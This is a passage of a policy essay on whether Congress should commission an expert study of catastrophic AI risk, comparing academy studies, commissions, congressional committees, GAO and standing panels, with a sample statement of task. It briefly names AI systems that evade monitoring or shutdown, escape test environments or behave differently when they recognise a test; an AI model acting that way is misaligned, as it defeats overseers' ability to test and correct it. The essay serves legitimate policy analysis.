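Democrats won both chambers in the elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democratic control may not produce agreement. Some incoming committee leaders soon lobbied against a single House panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, that most bills still need 60 votes in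 the Senate, and that Democrats disagree about licences and liability.

A good study could narrow the argument, because parts of it are claims that experts can check. Johnson's position depends on how much a given rule would slow American companies compared with Chinese ones. A bipartisan House bill would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and its value depends on whether they can do so reliably. But Johnson and Sanders also want different things, which no report will change.

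### Whether the risks are too speculative

Some critics think the long-term risks are too speculative to deserve an official inquiry. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (late 2023), Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, compared talk of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. No such black hole appeared, and Omaar thought it would have been misguided to halt physics research because of a hypothetical disaster.

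She still thought one of the most necessary tasks was to understand better how AI could cause such harm, because experts disagreed and policymakers could not know who was right. But she warned that research on AI safety was so young that a scientific panel like the one on climate change might find only "a brittle consensus". She suggested an institute that would define AGI, design tests for it, and plan what to do if somebody built it.

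The collider case supports a study more than it counts against one. CERN had physicists examine the fear of black holes, and they could answer it convincingly because cosmic rays had struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm. Advanced AI has no such natural record, so a committee couldn't offer the same reassurance. The worry about a brittle consensus is harder to answer. It would help to ask the members what evidence would change their minds in either direction, and which measures make sense whoever turns out to be right, instead of asking for a single probability.

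Trump's later "hoax" dismissal is much blunter than anything Omaar told the senators, but other doubters now want to prepare. Fist and colleagues think it unclear how far automated research would speed up AI or how severe the risks would be, and aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. They still favour acting now on measures that would have little downside if the danger never came. Egan and colleagues reject policies built solely on speculative fears but also want the government to prepare. The break-in at Hugging Face made it harder to call the whole subject speculative.

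### Whether enough reports exist

There is already plenty to read about AI and its risks. Saeri and colleagues took their list of 24 risks from a review that found 1,725 documented risks in 74 earlier frameworks. Kearney notes that besides the Academies' own reports, *Issues in Science and Technology* has published dozens of essays on AI. More reports are due from the UN panel and the White House task force.

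Another list of what might go wrong would mostly repeat the last one. But neither of the main official reviews used a balanced committee to estimate what each of a few contested measures would achieve and cost, and to record where the members disagreed. Bengio and colleagues weighed the evidence but did not recommend policies. The Gladstone plan did recommend policies, but its three authors did not need anyone else to agree.

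A sponsor should read the existing reports first and ask only for what they lack. This would make the new study shorter, since the committee could take the basic description of the risks from those reports.

### Whether the money should pay for testing instead

The government could instead spend its money on testing models itself. It has a small body for this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Several proposals would make it much bigger.

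- The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published a plan for an enlarged centre called CAISI+. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost at $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. CAISI had about $10 million a year in mid-2025. Some of the new money would go on a secure computing facility with no connection to outside networks, because certain tests need a model's weights and foreign governments might try to steal them.
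- Egan and colleagues want $59.2 million a year for CAISI. They give its 2025 budget as between $10 million and $20 million, and say its British counterpart will receive $88 million for 2026.
- A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

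The same month, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. He also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The argument for testing first is strong, because much of the evidence a committee would weigh about a new model doesn't exist until someone runs the tests. A permanent laboratory can also examine models that come out after a report is finished.

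However, a study and a laboratory are more likely to compete for people than for money. Few experts outside the companies understand the most capable models, and both would want those experts. An academy study usually costs a few million dollars at most, a small part of any of these budgets.

Tests and expert studies also answer different questions. A test can show that a model writes working attack code, but it can't determine how much risk the public should accept or what officials should do about the model. Better tests alone would not have settled the legal questions raised in June 2026, when the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. The administration lifted the controls by the end of the month. Lawmakers of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, according to Lau and colleagues.

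The FAS plan includes both testing and a study. The Government Accountability Office would assess the enlarged centre after three years, and the National Academies would study whether its science was rigorous. If Congress will pay for only one, it should choose the testing, because later studies will depend on the results.

### Whether a study is a way to delay

Politicians can always put off a decision they dislike by asking for more research. Saeri and colleagues, whose survey shows how much experts still disagree, conclude that their findings call for action "rather than further delay". Egan and colleagues think that a wait-and-see approach would be "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks, because safeguards take time to develop. The evidence also may not improve while officials wait. In WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, Nat Purser, whose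 institute supports compulsory audits of AI developers, says that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

Whether a study causes delay depends on what would happen without it. According to National Law Review, many AI bills may not become law before the 2028 election. If so, a study that began in 2027 would delay very little, and the next president could use it. A study is more harmful when it replaces a measure that already has the votes to pass, or makes a risky policy easier to defend, as the climate study in the 1980 synthetic fuels act might have done.

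Baird wants Congress to set up a commission quickly and require embedded independent reviewers right away, rather than choose between the two.

An invented example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and the disaster it prevents costs 50, in any unit, and there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is real. The safeguard stops all harm that has not yet happened, and the cost of the study is small enough to ignore.

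- Acting now costs 10, whether or not the danger is real.
- Never acting costs 15 on average, which is 30 percent of 50.
- Waiting for a perfect study costs 3 + 15d on average, where d is the share of the harm that falls during the wait. If the danger is real, the government suffers 50d while it waits and then pays 10 for the safeguard. Thirty percent of that total is 3 + 15d. If the danger is not real, the government pays nothing.

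Waiting is better than acting now only if 3 + 15d is less than 10, so d, the share of the harm that would arrive before the report, must be below about 0.47. If half the harm would arrive before the report, the government should not wait, even if the report would give a perfect answer.

Real studies make mistakes, which lowers the figure. Suppose the study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. When it misses a real danger, the government doesn't buy the safeguard and suffers the full loss of 50. When it raises a false alarm, the government spends 10 for no benefit. A real danger costs 18 + 40d on average, and multiplying that by its 30 percent probability gives 5.4 + 12d. False alarms add 1.4. The total is 6.8 + 12d, so waiting is better only if d is below about 0.27. If the study is right only 60 percent of the time, waiting is never better, because the government ought to buy the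 safeguard even after a reassuring report.

Governments also ignore good advice. If the study is perfect but Congress has only an even chance of acting on a true warning, the expected loss from waiting is 9 + 7.5d, so waiting is worthwhile only if d is below about 0.13.

We can now add a temporary measure that costs 2, prevents 80 percent of the harm during the study, and ends when the study does. The table gives the average cost of each choice.

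| Share of harm that falls during the study | Act now | Wait for a perfect study | Wait for a study that is right 80% of the time | Temporary measure and a perfect study | Temporary measure and a study that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| 40% | 10 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| 60% | 10 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 |

With these numbers, the temporary measure is always better than acting now, and it is better than just waiting when d is above about 0.17. Below that, so little harm occurs during the study that the measure's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The last column stays at 8.8 because the temporary measure and the study each fail to prevent a fifth of the harm, so the timing of the harm doesn't matter.

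Fist and colleagues give five criteria that would suit a measure of this kind. It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should cost little if the danger proves unlikely. It should also avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

A duty to report accidents comes close. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The main risk is that a temporary rule gains supporters and stays in force after it is no longer needed, in which case it costs more than 2.

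### When to ask for one

We can use the same invented numbers to see which disagreements a study needs to settle. Acting now is better than never acting if the chance of real danger is above 20 percent (10 divided by 50). If all the experts put it above 20 percent, Congress could act without finding out whether it was 30 or 60 percent. If some said 5 percent and others said 30, finding out who was right would be very useful.

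A study is worth asking for when:

- a legislature or an official has a particular decision to make, and plausible findings would change it
- the dispute is mainly about facts, or about which safeguards work
- the committee can see evidence that earlier reviewers could not
- the government can take cheap, reversible measures in the meantime

It is not worth asking for when:

- the measure in question makes sense on every serious estimate of the risk
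- most of the harm would probably come before the report
- the evidence does not exist yet and only testing can produce it
- the sponsor offers the study in exchange for dropping a bill that would otherwise pass

On these grounds Congress doesn't need a study before it requires companies to report accidents. The power to stop a company's work is a harder case. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The official reviews have not settled what evidence should meet that standard. Few people outside the companies have seen the most relevant tests, and a mistake in either direction would be serious. A committee could usefully advise on that standard before the secretary has to apply it in an emergency.

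## Choosing who should do the study

Five kinds of body could advise Congress on when the commerce secretary may stop a company's work: a National Academies committee, a commission, a committee of members of Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), or a standing panel that reports repeatedly. They differ mainly in who picks the members, whether companies have to give them evidence, and whether they may say what the law should be.

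### An academy study

The sponsor of a consensus study cannot choose the committee's members or edit its report. This is the main reason to use the Academies, since a report that the sponsor could have rewritten would persuade few of the sponsor's opponents. The encryption committee showed this independence when it advised the government against pushing its key escrow plan on the public, even though the Defense Department had signed the contract for the study.

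The main drawback of a national academy study is that it is slow. The biology report came out about 16 months after the executive order that called for it. The encryption report came out two and a half years after the act that called for it, and the jobs report nearly four years after its act. Outside review accounts for some of that time, but it also catches overstated claims before opponents in Congress do.

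The Academies' other weakness is their heavy reliance on federal contracts, many of which they lost in 2025. A study with its own funding can still go ahead, but the Academies now have less to spend on starting one themselves. The losses also give them a reason not to annoy the agencies that still pay them, though this is a risk rather than a documented failing. Before signing, a sponsor should ask for the latest accounts and find out which experienced staff would run the study.

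Congress can order a study by law and set aside the money, but an agency still has to sign the contract. Officials were slow to sign the contract for the encryption study and to fund the 1980 climate study in full. An administration that regards AI catastrophe as a hoax could be slower still. Private funding avoids this delay, as it did for Fink's committee on biotechnology, but many of the foundations that pay for work on AI risk already hold firm views on that risk.

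### A commission

A commission is a temporary body that Congress creates by law, with members chosen by political leaders. The National AI Commission Act, a 2023 House bill that did not become law, would have set one up with 20 members, split evenly between the parties. A majority would have required 11 votes, so no recommendation could have passed without support from at least one member chosen by the other party. A commission like this is a good way to find out which rules might get through Congress, but a poor way to answer technical questions such as whether a model can copy itself.

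The Economy of the Future Commission Act, a 2026 bill, would require its commission to report after seven months and again after 13. Its title suggests that the commission would study the economy and leave loss of control over AI to another body.

Baird proposed a broader commission in October 2026, with a first report after six months. Its members would include the leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, former officials, independent experts, and people from public interest groups and companies, AI developers among them. They would answer four questions:

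- What should the federal government do about AI, and which abilities does it have or urgently need?
- What are the duties of those who develop AI systems and those who deploy them, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should information about risks pass between developers, agencies and allied countries?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

These are good questions for a commission because most of them are about who should have which powers. On the first, Baird points out that the government's AI testing centre is part of an agency that writes voluntary standards and does not regulate. None of the four is about how likely a catastrophe is. Baird treats the need to act as settled, but many of the people whose votes a law would need do not agree. A commission that started from her premise would have to persuade them of it or do without their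 votes.

Baird's precedents are encouraging, but their circumstances were different. After the Cold War, some in Congress argued that the CIA had lost its purpose. A congressional commission instead proposed turning the intelligence agencies toward newer threats such as terrorism. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened a task force on how agencies could share intelligence to prevent attacks while protecting civil liberties. It produced a plan within six months, and agencies began to carry it out. By her account, which is a judgment of her own organisation's work, the official 9/11 Commission took up those ideas over the next 20 months, and they became law. The 9/11 Commission was also investigating an attack that everyone agreed had happened, while an AI commission would spend much of its time on events that some of its members thought would never happen.

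The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to develop a strategy against cyberattacks, included sitting legislators. Federal News Network reported that its leading recommendations went into the annual defence bill. That bill passes nearly every year, so legislators who helped write a recommendation have a regular chance to get it into law. Baird's plan to include committee leaders would give an AI commission the same advantage.

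Her timetable, which had Congress ready to act by spring 2027, looks optimistic. Six months from the start of December 2026 runs to June, even with no time allowed for passing a law, choosing members and hiring staff. The National Security Commission on AI took more than two years to publish its final report. The president could also veto the bill to create a commission.

### A committee of Congress

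Congress can avoid a presidential veto by having its own members do the study. Either chamber can pass a resolution to create a select committee on a particular subject, and the two together can create a joint committee with members from both. Neither kind needs the president's approval. In the Senate, opponents could still insist on 60 votes, as they can with most bills.

Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* bases its case for the committee on one danger, the automation of AI research, which the think tank considers serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Baird is a senior fellow there, so two people who turn to the think tank for advice could get different answers. Focusing on this danger is sensible because the Academies' reports barely cover it. But legislators may be able to address it sooner through an ordinary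 bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to make developers disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models.

Several senators want a committee with a wider brief. In September 2026 Ruben Gallego and then Ben Ray Luján asked the Senate's leaders for a bipartisan select committee. Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", and the committee he proposed would hold hearings, develop recommendations and coordinate work across the Senate. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports that his letter did not specify the committee's members or exact scope. In November John Hickenlooper put a similar idea to both candidates for Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen.

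Van Hollen preferred a joint committee, but he wanted legislation too. He planned to move bipartisan safety bills through the Senate and press existing committees to oversee the industry (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He promised basic safety legislation within 100 days, including mandatory independent evaluation of the leading developers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. He lost to Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said whether he wants such a committee.

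The senators who run the existing committees are a bigger obstacle. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders did not commit himself either, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Luján and Van Hollen tried to calm such worries by promising that the new body would add to the work of existing committees and not take it over. Limiting the select committee this way makes it easier to create but less useful, because if it can't write bills, it has to persuade the same chairmen who didn't want it.

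In December 2024, after almost a year of similar work, a House task force published 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Its guiding principles included an incremental approach and leaving regulation to the agencies that already oversee each industry, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that such working groups have not advanced bills beyond basic proposals and road maps.

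Unlike an academy, a committee of Congress can have the power to compel evidence. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats gain control of subpoenas in both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. But the ordinary committees will have that power on the same day, so the need for company documents is not in itself a reason to create a new committee. The better reason is that one group of legislators and staff would learn the subject properly, instead of a dozen groups each learning part of it.

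Its members would still be politicians. If the majority and the minority publish separate accounts of the same test results, Congress will be no closer to agreeing on the facts.

### Congress's own experts

GAO already works for both parties in Congress and doesn't need a sponsor for each study. In 2019 it set up a team for science and technology assessment, whose staff include people trained in computer science. In October 2022, the Foundation for American Innovation proposed that this team look in particular at misinformation, cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure, and AGI. It expected the results to help Congress decide how much to spend on reducing the risks and which laws to pass.

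One detail in the proposal counts against relying on GAO alone. In 2019 GAO published an article that called AI with broad reasoning abilities highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Three years later the Foundation for American Innovation considered this out of date, and cited forecasts of a 50% chance of human-level or similarly transformative AI by 2055 or 2060. A small office can easily settle on one view of a subject that outside experts dispute. The proposal recommended that GAO read the work of four organisations that study AI risk and forecasting, one of which, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has since closed. That would have corrected only for too much scepticism, so GAO would need to read and question the sceptics as well.

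GAO also has to answer the question Congress asks. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have GAO evaluate how well federal agencies are adopting AI and identify laws that "unduly burden AI infrastructure", according to FedScoop. Those tasks may be worthwhile, but they won't produce a study of AI's dangers.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment for this kind of work and closed it in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, for the closure and wants Congress to rebuild the office. Legislators from both chambers, in equal numbers from each party, oversaw the office, which usually set out options without choosing among them. A revived office would serve Congress well for decades, but the question is urgent, and Congress would have to fund the office, staff it and let it earn some trust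 before either party relied on its findings. GAO already has the staff, and a committee chairman can request an assessment by letter.

GAO can demand records from federal agencies, including the results of the government's own model tests, but it has little power to demand records from private companies.

### A standing panel

The reviews discussed so far would end with a report, but research on AI risk gives a reason to prefer a body that keeps working afterwards. A risk model breaks the path to a disaster into steps and estimates how likely each one is. Suppose an attack on a power grid needs three steps, with chances of 50, 20 and 10 percent, each assuming the earlier steps succeed. The chance of the whole attack is 1 percent. If a new AI model raises the second figure to 60 percent, the total triples to 3 percent, but a published report would still contain the old estimate. After a workshop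 with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that progress depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update such models.

They also warn against expecting too much precision. Engineers developed these methods for nuclear plants and aircraft, where they can list most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, so nobody can write a complete list of its possible failures. A standing panel, unlike a committee that had dissolved, could add to the list as incidents occurred.

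The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations set up in 1988. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how it reaches agreement. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists picks authors from the nominees, balancing expertise, region, sex, institution and discipline. Three working groups deal with the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to limit it. The authors discuss disputed points, without voting, until they reach an agreement they can give reasons for. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to ranges of probability and may set out rival interpretations. Outside experts review the drafts several times.

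Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They may propose changes, and the scientists can veto any that misrepresent the science. Once governments have endorsed the summary, they are not supposed to reopen it in climate negotiations. The climate panel's real achievement is that oil exporters and low-lying island states negotiate from the same text, even though they still disagree about what to do.

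Critics of the climate panel argue that seeking consensus favours outcomes that scientists can estimate numerically and plays down extreme ones. The panel's 2007 report, for instance, gave ranges for sea level rise that left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets, because scientists did not yet know how to estimate them. Readers could therefore have mistaken the top of the range for the worst case.

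The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose seven of ten scientists put the chance of a disaster at 1 percent and the other three put it at 30 percent. All ten could sign a sentence saying the chance is at least 1 percent, but a government might most need to know about the three higher estimates. Line-by-line approval makes the problem worse, because the scientists can refuse a false sentence but may have to accept a vague one. A standing panel on AI should therefore publish the spread of its members' estimates next to any agreed text.

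The climate panel is also slow, with six full reports in 37 years. The UN's AI panel has moved faster, publishing a preliminary report about ten months after the General Assembly established it. Bommasani, writing before that panel formed, noted that President Trump's remarks at the United Nations in September 2025 might put the panel's role in doubt. A study meant to persuade the U.S. Congress probably can't rely on the UN panel.

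Bommasani proposes NeurIPS for the job. It is the leading AI research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He does not think the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2025 edition he helped write, should do it, because collecting the evidence already occupies over a hundred people for months. He considers the governments' AI summits too political. He suggests that NeurIPS could start modestly, with a year-round working group, a section for papers that try to settle policy disputes, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

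He would begin with narrow questions, such as which tests of AI models are valid and reliable enough to use in law, and how to decide which developers a law should cover. Researchers disagree about using training compute as a threshold, for example, but they might agree on how well each alternative predicts danger and how hard it is to measure. This is more promising than asking a conference whether AI will escape human control. If researchers agreed on which tests reveal whether a model can break into computers, the commerce secretary could use their answer directly.

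Bommasani expects two objections. Many researchers will think that policy is not the conference's business, and he replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on regulation. Others will say that AI researchers disagree too much. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who differ about the long term can still agree on better ways of measuring. That seems right for questions about tests. He also acknowledges a harder problem, which is that the conference depends on AI companies for much of its funding and many of their employees attend. He thinks rules on conflicts of interest can deal with this. Such rules might work for reviewing a paper, but a survey of everyone at the conference would include the companies' staff.

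A standing panel could also be national. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, back a permanent AI safety board inside the Commerce Department, according to IBTimes UK. That location would put the board close to the secretary who had to act on its advice, but it would also make it easier for a president to put pressure on the board.

### The forms side by side

| Form | Who appoints | Who pays | Power to compel evidence | Time to first report | May it prescribe policy? |
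|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy consensus study | The Academies | The sponsor | None | 16 months to nearly four years after the order, in three cases | Yes, within its statement of task |
| Commission | Political leaders, often from both parties | Congress | Only if the law creating it grants subpoenas | Six or seven months in the 2026 proposals | Yes |
| Select or joint committee of Congress | Leaders of the two chambers | Congress | Yes, if its founding resolution grants subpoenas | No fixed time; hearings can start early | Yes, though other committees may write the bills |
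| GAO technology assessment | GAO, from its own staff | Congress, through GAO's budget | Over federal agencies; little over private companies | Congress can set a deadline | Yes |
| International standing panel | Governments nominate; the climate panel's bureau or the UN selects | Governments | None | Ten months for the UN's AI panel, about two years for the climate panel | No |

The bodies that can report soonest are the ones politicians control most closely. A government in a hurry will be tempted to use one, but if the other party distrusts that body, the study may have to be done again.

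### Matching the form to the need

The commerce secretary's proposed power to suspend a company's work raises several kinds of questions, which suit different bodies. An academy committee is best placed to say which test results show that a model could cause a catastrophe and how often those tests are wrong, because both sides have some reason to trust it. How much risk justifies closing down a business, and who hears the company's appeal, are questions for a commission with members from both parties, which has an authority on them that scientists lack. If the dispute is about what a company knew before an accident, Congress should use a committee with subpoena power. GAO is enough to check whether federal agencies are ready to use the power to suspend work. The tests will need revising with each generation of models, and a standing panel should do that.

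One body can sometimes do several of these jobs. The encryption committee both assessed the technology and recommended a law, and its report held up well. But its task was easier in one respect, because its members largely agreed on what encryption could do. With AI, people dispute the facts as well as the policy, and opponents of a proposed law will attack the science to defeat the bill. If an academy committee has already published the facts under its own name, a senator can accept them and still vote against the commission's bill.

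Combining an academy study with a commission is worth the trouble when Congress needs agreed facts as well as a law that both parties can support. The Markle task force and the 9/11 Commission worked in roughly this way, with outsiders developing ideas that an official body turned into legislation.

A commission and an academy study are hard to combine because they run at different speeds. If Congress ordered both in March 2027, a commission on the timetable of the Economy of the Future Commission Act would finish in April 2028. An academy committee that matched the fastest of the three cases would report in July 2028, too late for the commission to use. Congress could give the commission a later deadline, or ask the Academies to begin with a rapid expert consultation on two or three factual questions. A consultation cannot recommend policy, but the commission would do that.

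Using both a commission and an academy study costs more than using one, and each body can use the other as an excuse to wait. If the only question is whether a test works, a commission adds nothing. An academy study would only delay the debate if everyone accepts the facts but the parties disagree about liability.

A president who opposes the study can veto the bill creating the commission and stop an agency from signing a contract with the Academies. Congress could then run a more modest study by itself. A committee chairman could ask GAO for a technology assessment in January 2027 and subpoena company records while GAO worked. The Academies have helped GAO find experts for such assessments before, so some of the same scientists could take part.

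## Setting the question, the committee and the access to evidence

A sponsor that chooses an academy study gives up control over the committee and the report. It can best shape the work at the start, when it negotiates the question. It can also help the committee get evidence from companies and agencies, because the Academies have no power to demand it.

### The steps of a consensus study

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates the outside groups that advise federal agencies. The act's general definition, now in the U.S. Code (2024), excludes committees that the Academy creates, and Congress gave those committees separate rules in 1997. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, an agency may not use a committee's advice if any federal official managed or controlled the committee, or if the Academy broke the rules on appointments, meetings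 and publication. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Management Regulation* (2011) requires the Academy to certify that it substantially complied.

These rules apply when a committee works under an agreement with an agency. A foundation that pays for a study should ask for the same terms in its contract, since opponents could easily attack a report produced under looser terms.

The Academies divide a study into four stages: defining the study, choosing the committee, gathering evidence and drafting, and review (description reproduced in Environmental Protection Agency, 2016). In practice, a sponsor will notice eight steps.

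1. Task: The Academies' staff and board members work with the sponsor to write the statement of task and settle the study's length and cost. As the National Academies described the process in 2016, the executive committee of their governing board must then approve the task, work plan and budget.
2. Contract: The sponsor signs a contract for that task and provides the money.
3. Nominations: The Academies collect names, often far more than they need. A study of misinformation about science drew over 350 nominations for 14 seats, according to Social Science Space's *NAS Announces Committee Studying Misinformation on Science* (2022).
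4. Public comment: The Academies publish the names and short biographies of the provisional members. The public then has 20 calendar days to comment, as the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* page explains, and a new period opens if members join later.
5. Meetings: Sessions at which the committee hears from outsiders are open, unless they would disclose matters that the Freedom of Information Act exempts, such as classified information or trade secrets. The members deliberate in private, and the Academy publishes a brief summary of who attended and what they discussed.
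6. Drafting: The draft goes to reviewers only after every author is satisfied with it.
7. Outside review: Experts send comments, which reach the committee without their names. One or two outside arbiters then judge the revised draft.
8. Release: Neither the sponsor nor the public sees the report until the review is over and every author has approved the final text. The Academy then names the reviewers but keeps their comments confidential.

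The National Academies tell reviewers to check that a report answers every part of its task and doesn't go beyond it, so a sponsor can't fix a badly worded task later by asking the committee to cover something else. The Academies also ask for recommendations aimed at specific actors who have the power to carry them out.

### How a statement of task goes wrong

According to *Principles and practices that guide our work*, the National Academies will not take on work that has too little evidence behind it or a foregone conclusion, and they avoid projects that would require value judgments. They also want a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice. A request to show that AI development must stop would have a foregone conclusion, and the Academies might reject a request for the probability of human extinction for lack of evidence. They also avoid sponsors that people may view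 as advocates, which could rule out some of the foundations that pay for work on AI risk.

Other tasks are approved but lead to weak reports. Some ask for too much. If a committee had to "assess the risks of AI" and gave ten pages to each of the 24 kinds of risk in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, it would fill 240 pages before comparing any two of them.

A sponsor can also omit, deliberately or not, to ask for recommendations. The jobs committee described its work as reviewing current knowledge, identifying open questions, and describing research opportunities and data needs. That probably explains why it offered "opportunities" and seldom said who should pursue them.

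Splitting the subject by date would be a mistake, because experts do not agree on the timing of advances in AI, as the jobs committee found. A sponsor might ask for near-term risks up to 2030 in one part and long-term risks in another, so that the argument about superintelligence does not delay the findings on fraud. The members would then have to agree on when each risk would arise before they could decide where it belonged, and they might still be wrong. In March 2025 the biology committee judged that AI tools could not design a new virus, so a task split by date might have put virus design in the long-term part. Scientists soon used AI to generate new viruses that infect bacteria.

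### A task based on capabilities

The sponsor can instead ask what follows if AI reaches a stated capability, whenever that happens. Such a task might read:

> A committee of the National Academies will advise Congress and the Secretary of Commerce on AI systems that can, without human help, break into well-defended computer networks, do most of the work of building more capable AI, or evade monitoring or shutdown. For each capability, regardless of when it arrives, the committee will assess what harms could follow, how strong the evidence is, and how reliably current tests detect the capability. It will compare the benefits and drawbacks of restricting access, suspending development and requiring outside monitoring, and recommend what evidence should trigger each measure, for several levels of risk that Congress might accept. The committee will examine non-public evidence where necessary.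 Where members disagree, it will report the range of their judgments and what evidence would change them.

The opening names Congress, which can write the rule, and the commerce secretary, who would have to apply it if the FRONTIER Act or something like it became law. The Academies' earlier reports mostly missed the three capabilities. The first has partly arrived, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The second covers the automation of AI research, and the third defines loss of control in a way that people can test. The phrase "whenever it arrives" means the committee does not have to forecast when that will be.

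The item on harms covers the strength of the evidence because the Academies might otherwise decline to study systems that don't exist yet. The item on tests matters most to the secretary, who would have to rely on the test results in an emergency. The comparison of measures would fill the main gap in the existing official reviews.

The item on triggers leaves Congress to decide what level of risk the public should tolerate. Suppose a safeguard is meant to stop a model from escaping its test environment. If Congress would accept one failure in 100 attempts, about 300 trials without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the safeguard met that standard. If it would accept only one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 such trials. The committee can work out the evidence required for each level. It may also find that no existing test could show that a safeguard meets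 the strictest level, perhaps because models behave differently when they recognise a test.

The sentence on non-public evidence gives the Academies a reason to negotiate with companies from the first day. The last sentence requires the committee to report disagreement, so reviewers will notice if the committee hides it.

"Well-defended" and "most of the work" are vague in this wording, and the committee would first have to define them in terms that a tester could apply. The study would also exclude any danger missing from the list. The Academies allow substantive changes during a project, but only if every sponsor agrees, so an AI study would be easier to correct with one sponsor than with five.

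### Choosing the members

A committee of about fifteen people could cover this task. Several should know how companies train and test frontier models, and others should know computer security. Engineers from aviation or nuclear power would have experience approving machines whose failures are rare but serious. The committee also needs a statistician, economists who can estimate what a suspension would cost, lawyers who understand emergency powers, and someone who has run a hospital network or a power grid.

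The committee needs a balance of opinion as much as a balance of disciplines. Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021), a person with strong views may serve if new learning could still change those views, though the Academies may need to add members who hold contrasting ones. The committee can therefore include both someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy and someone who expects one, but it should not include anyone whose mind no evidence could change.

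A committee can satisfy the financial rules and still favor one side. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objected to a provisional committee on the future need for monkeys and other primates in research, in which ten of the 13 members had used animals in their own work. Only three had expertise in the alternatives, and two of those also used animals. The institute campaigns on the subject, but its concern is reasonable and applies to AI too. A committee made up mainly of people who build AI models would have a professional stake in concluding that building them is acceptable, and one drawn mainly from AI safety groups would have the opposite stake.

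### What counts as a conflict of interest

The Academies define a conflict mainly by money. A person has a conflict if the study could "directly and predictably" affect his or her financial interests, or those of a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child. Certain current ties to an organisation whose finances the study could affect in that way also count. A study of when to suspend AI development could affect every frontier developer, and probably the companies that sell them chips and computing. The table applies the policy to some likely candidates.

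| Candidate | Result under the policy |
|---|---|
| Current employee of a frontier developer | Conflict |
| Professor whom a developer now pays for advice, however little | Conflict, since income has no minimum |
| Former employee who still owns $15,000 or more of the developer's shares | Conflict |
| Unpaid director of a developer | Conflict |
| Former employee who left three years ago and owns no shares | May serve, with disclosure |
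| Unpaid member of a developer's scientific advisory board | May serve, with disclosure |
| Employee of a group that has taken a public position on suspending AI development | May serve, with disclosure |
| Professor with a merit-based research grant from a developer, free of restrictions | May serve, and need not disclose the grant on this ground |

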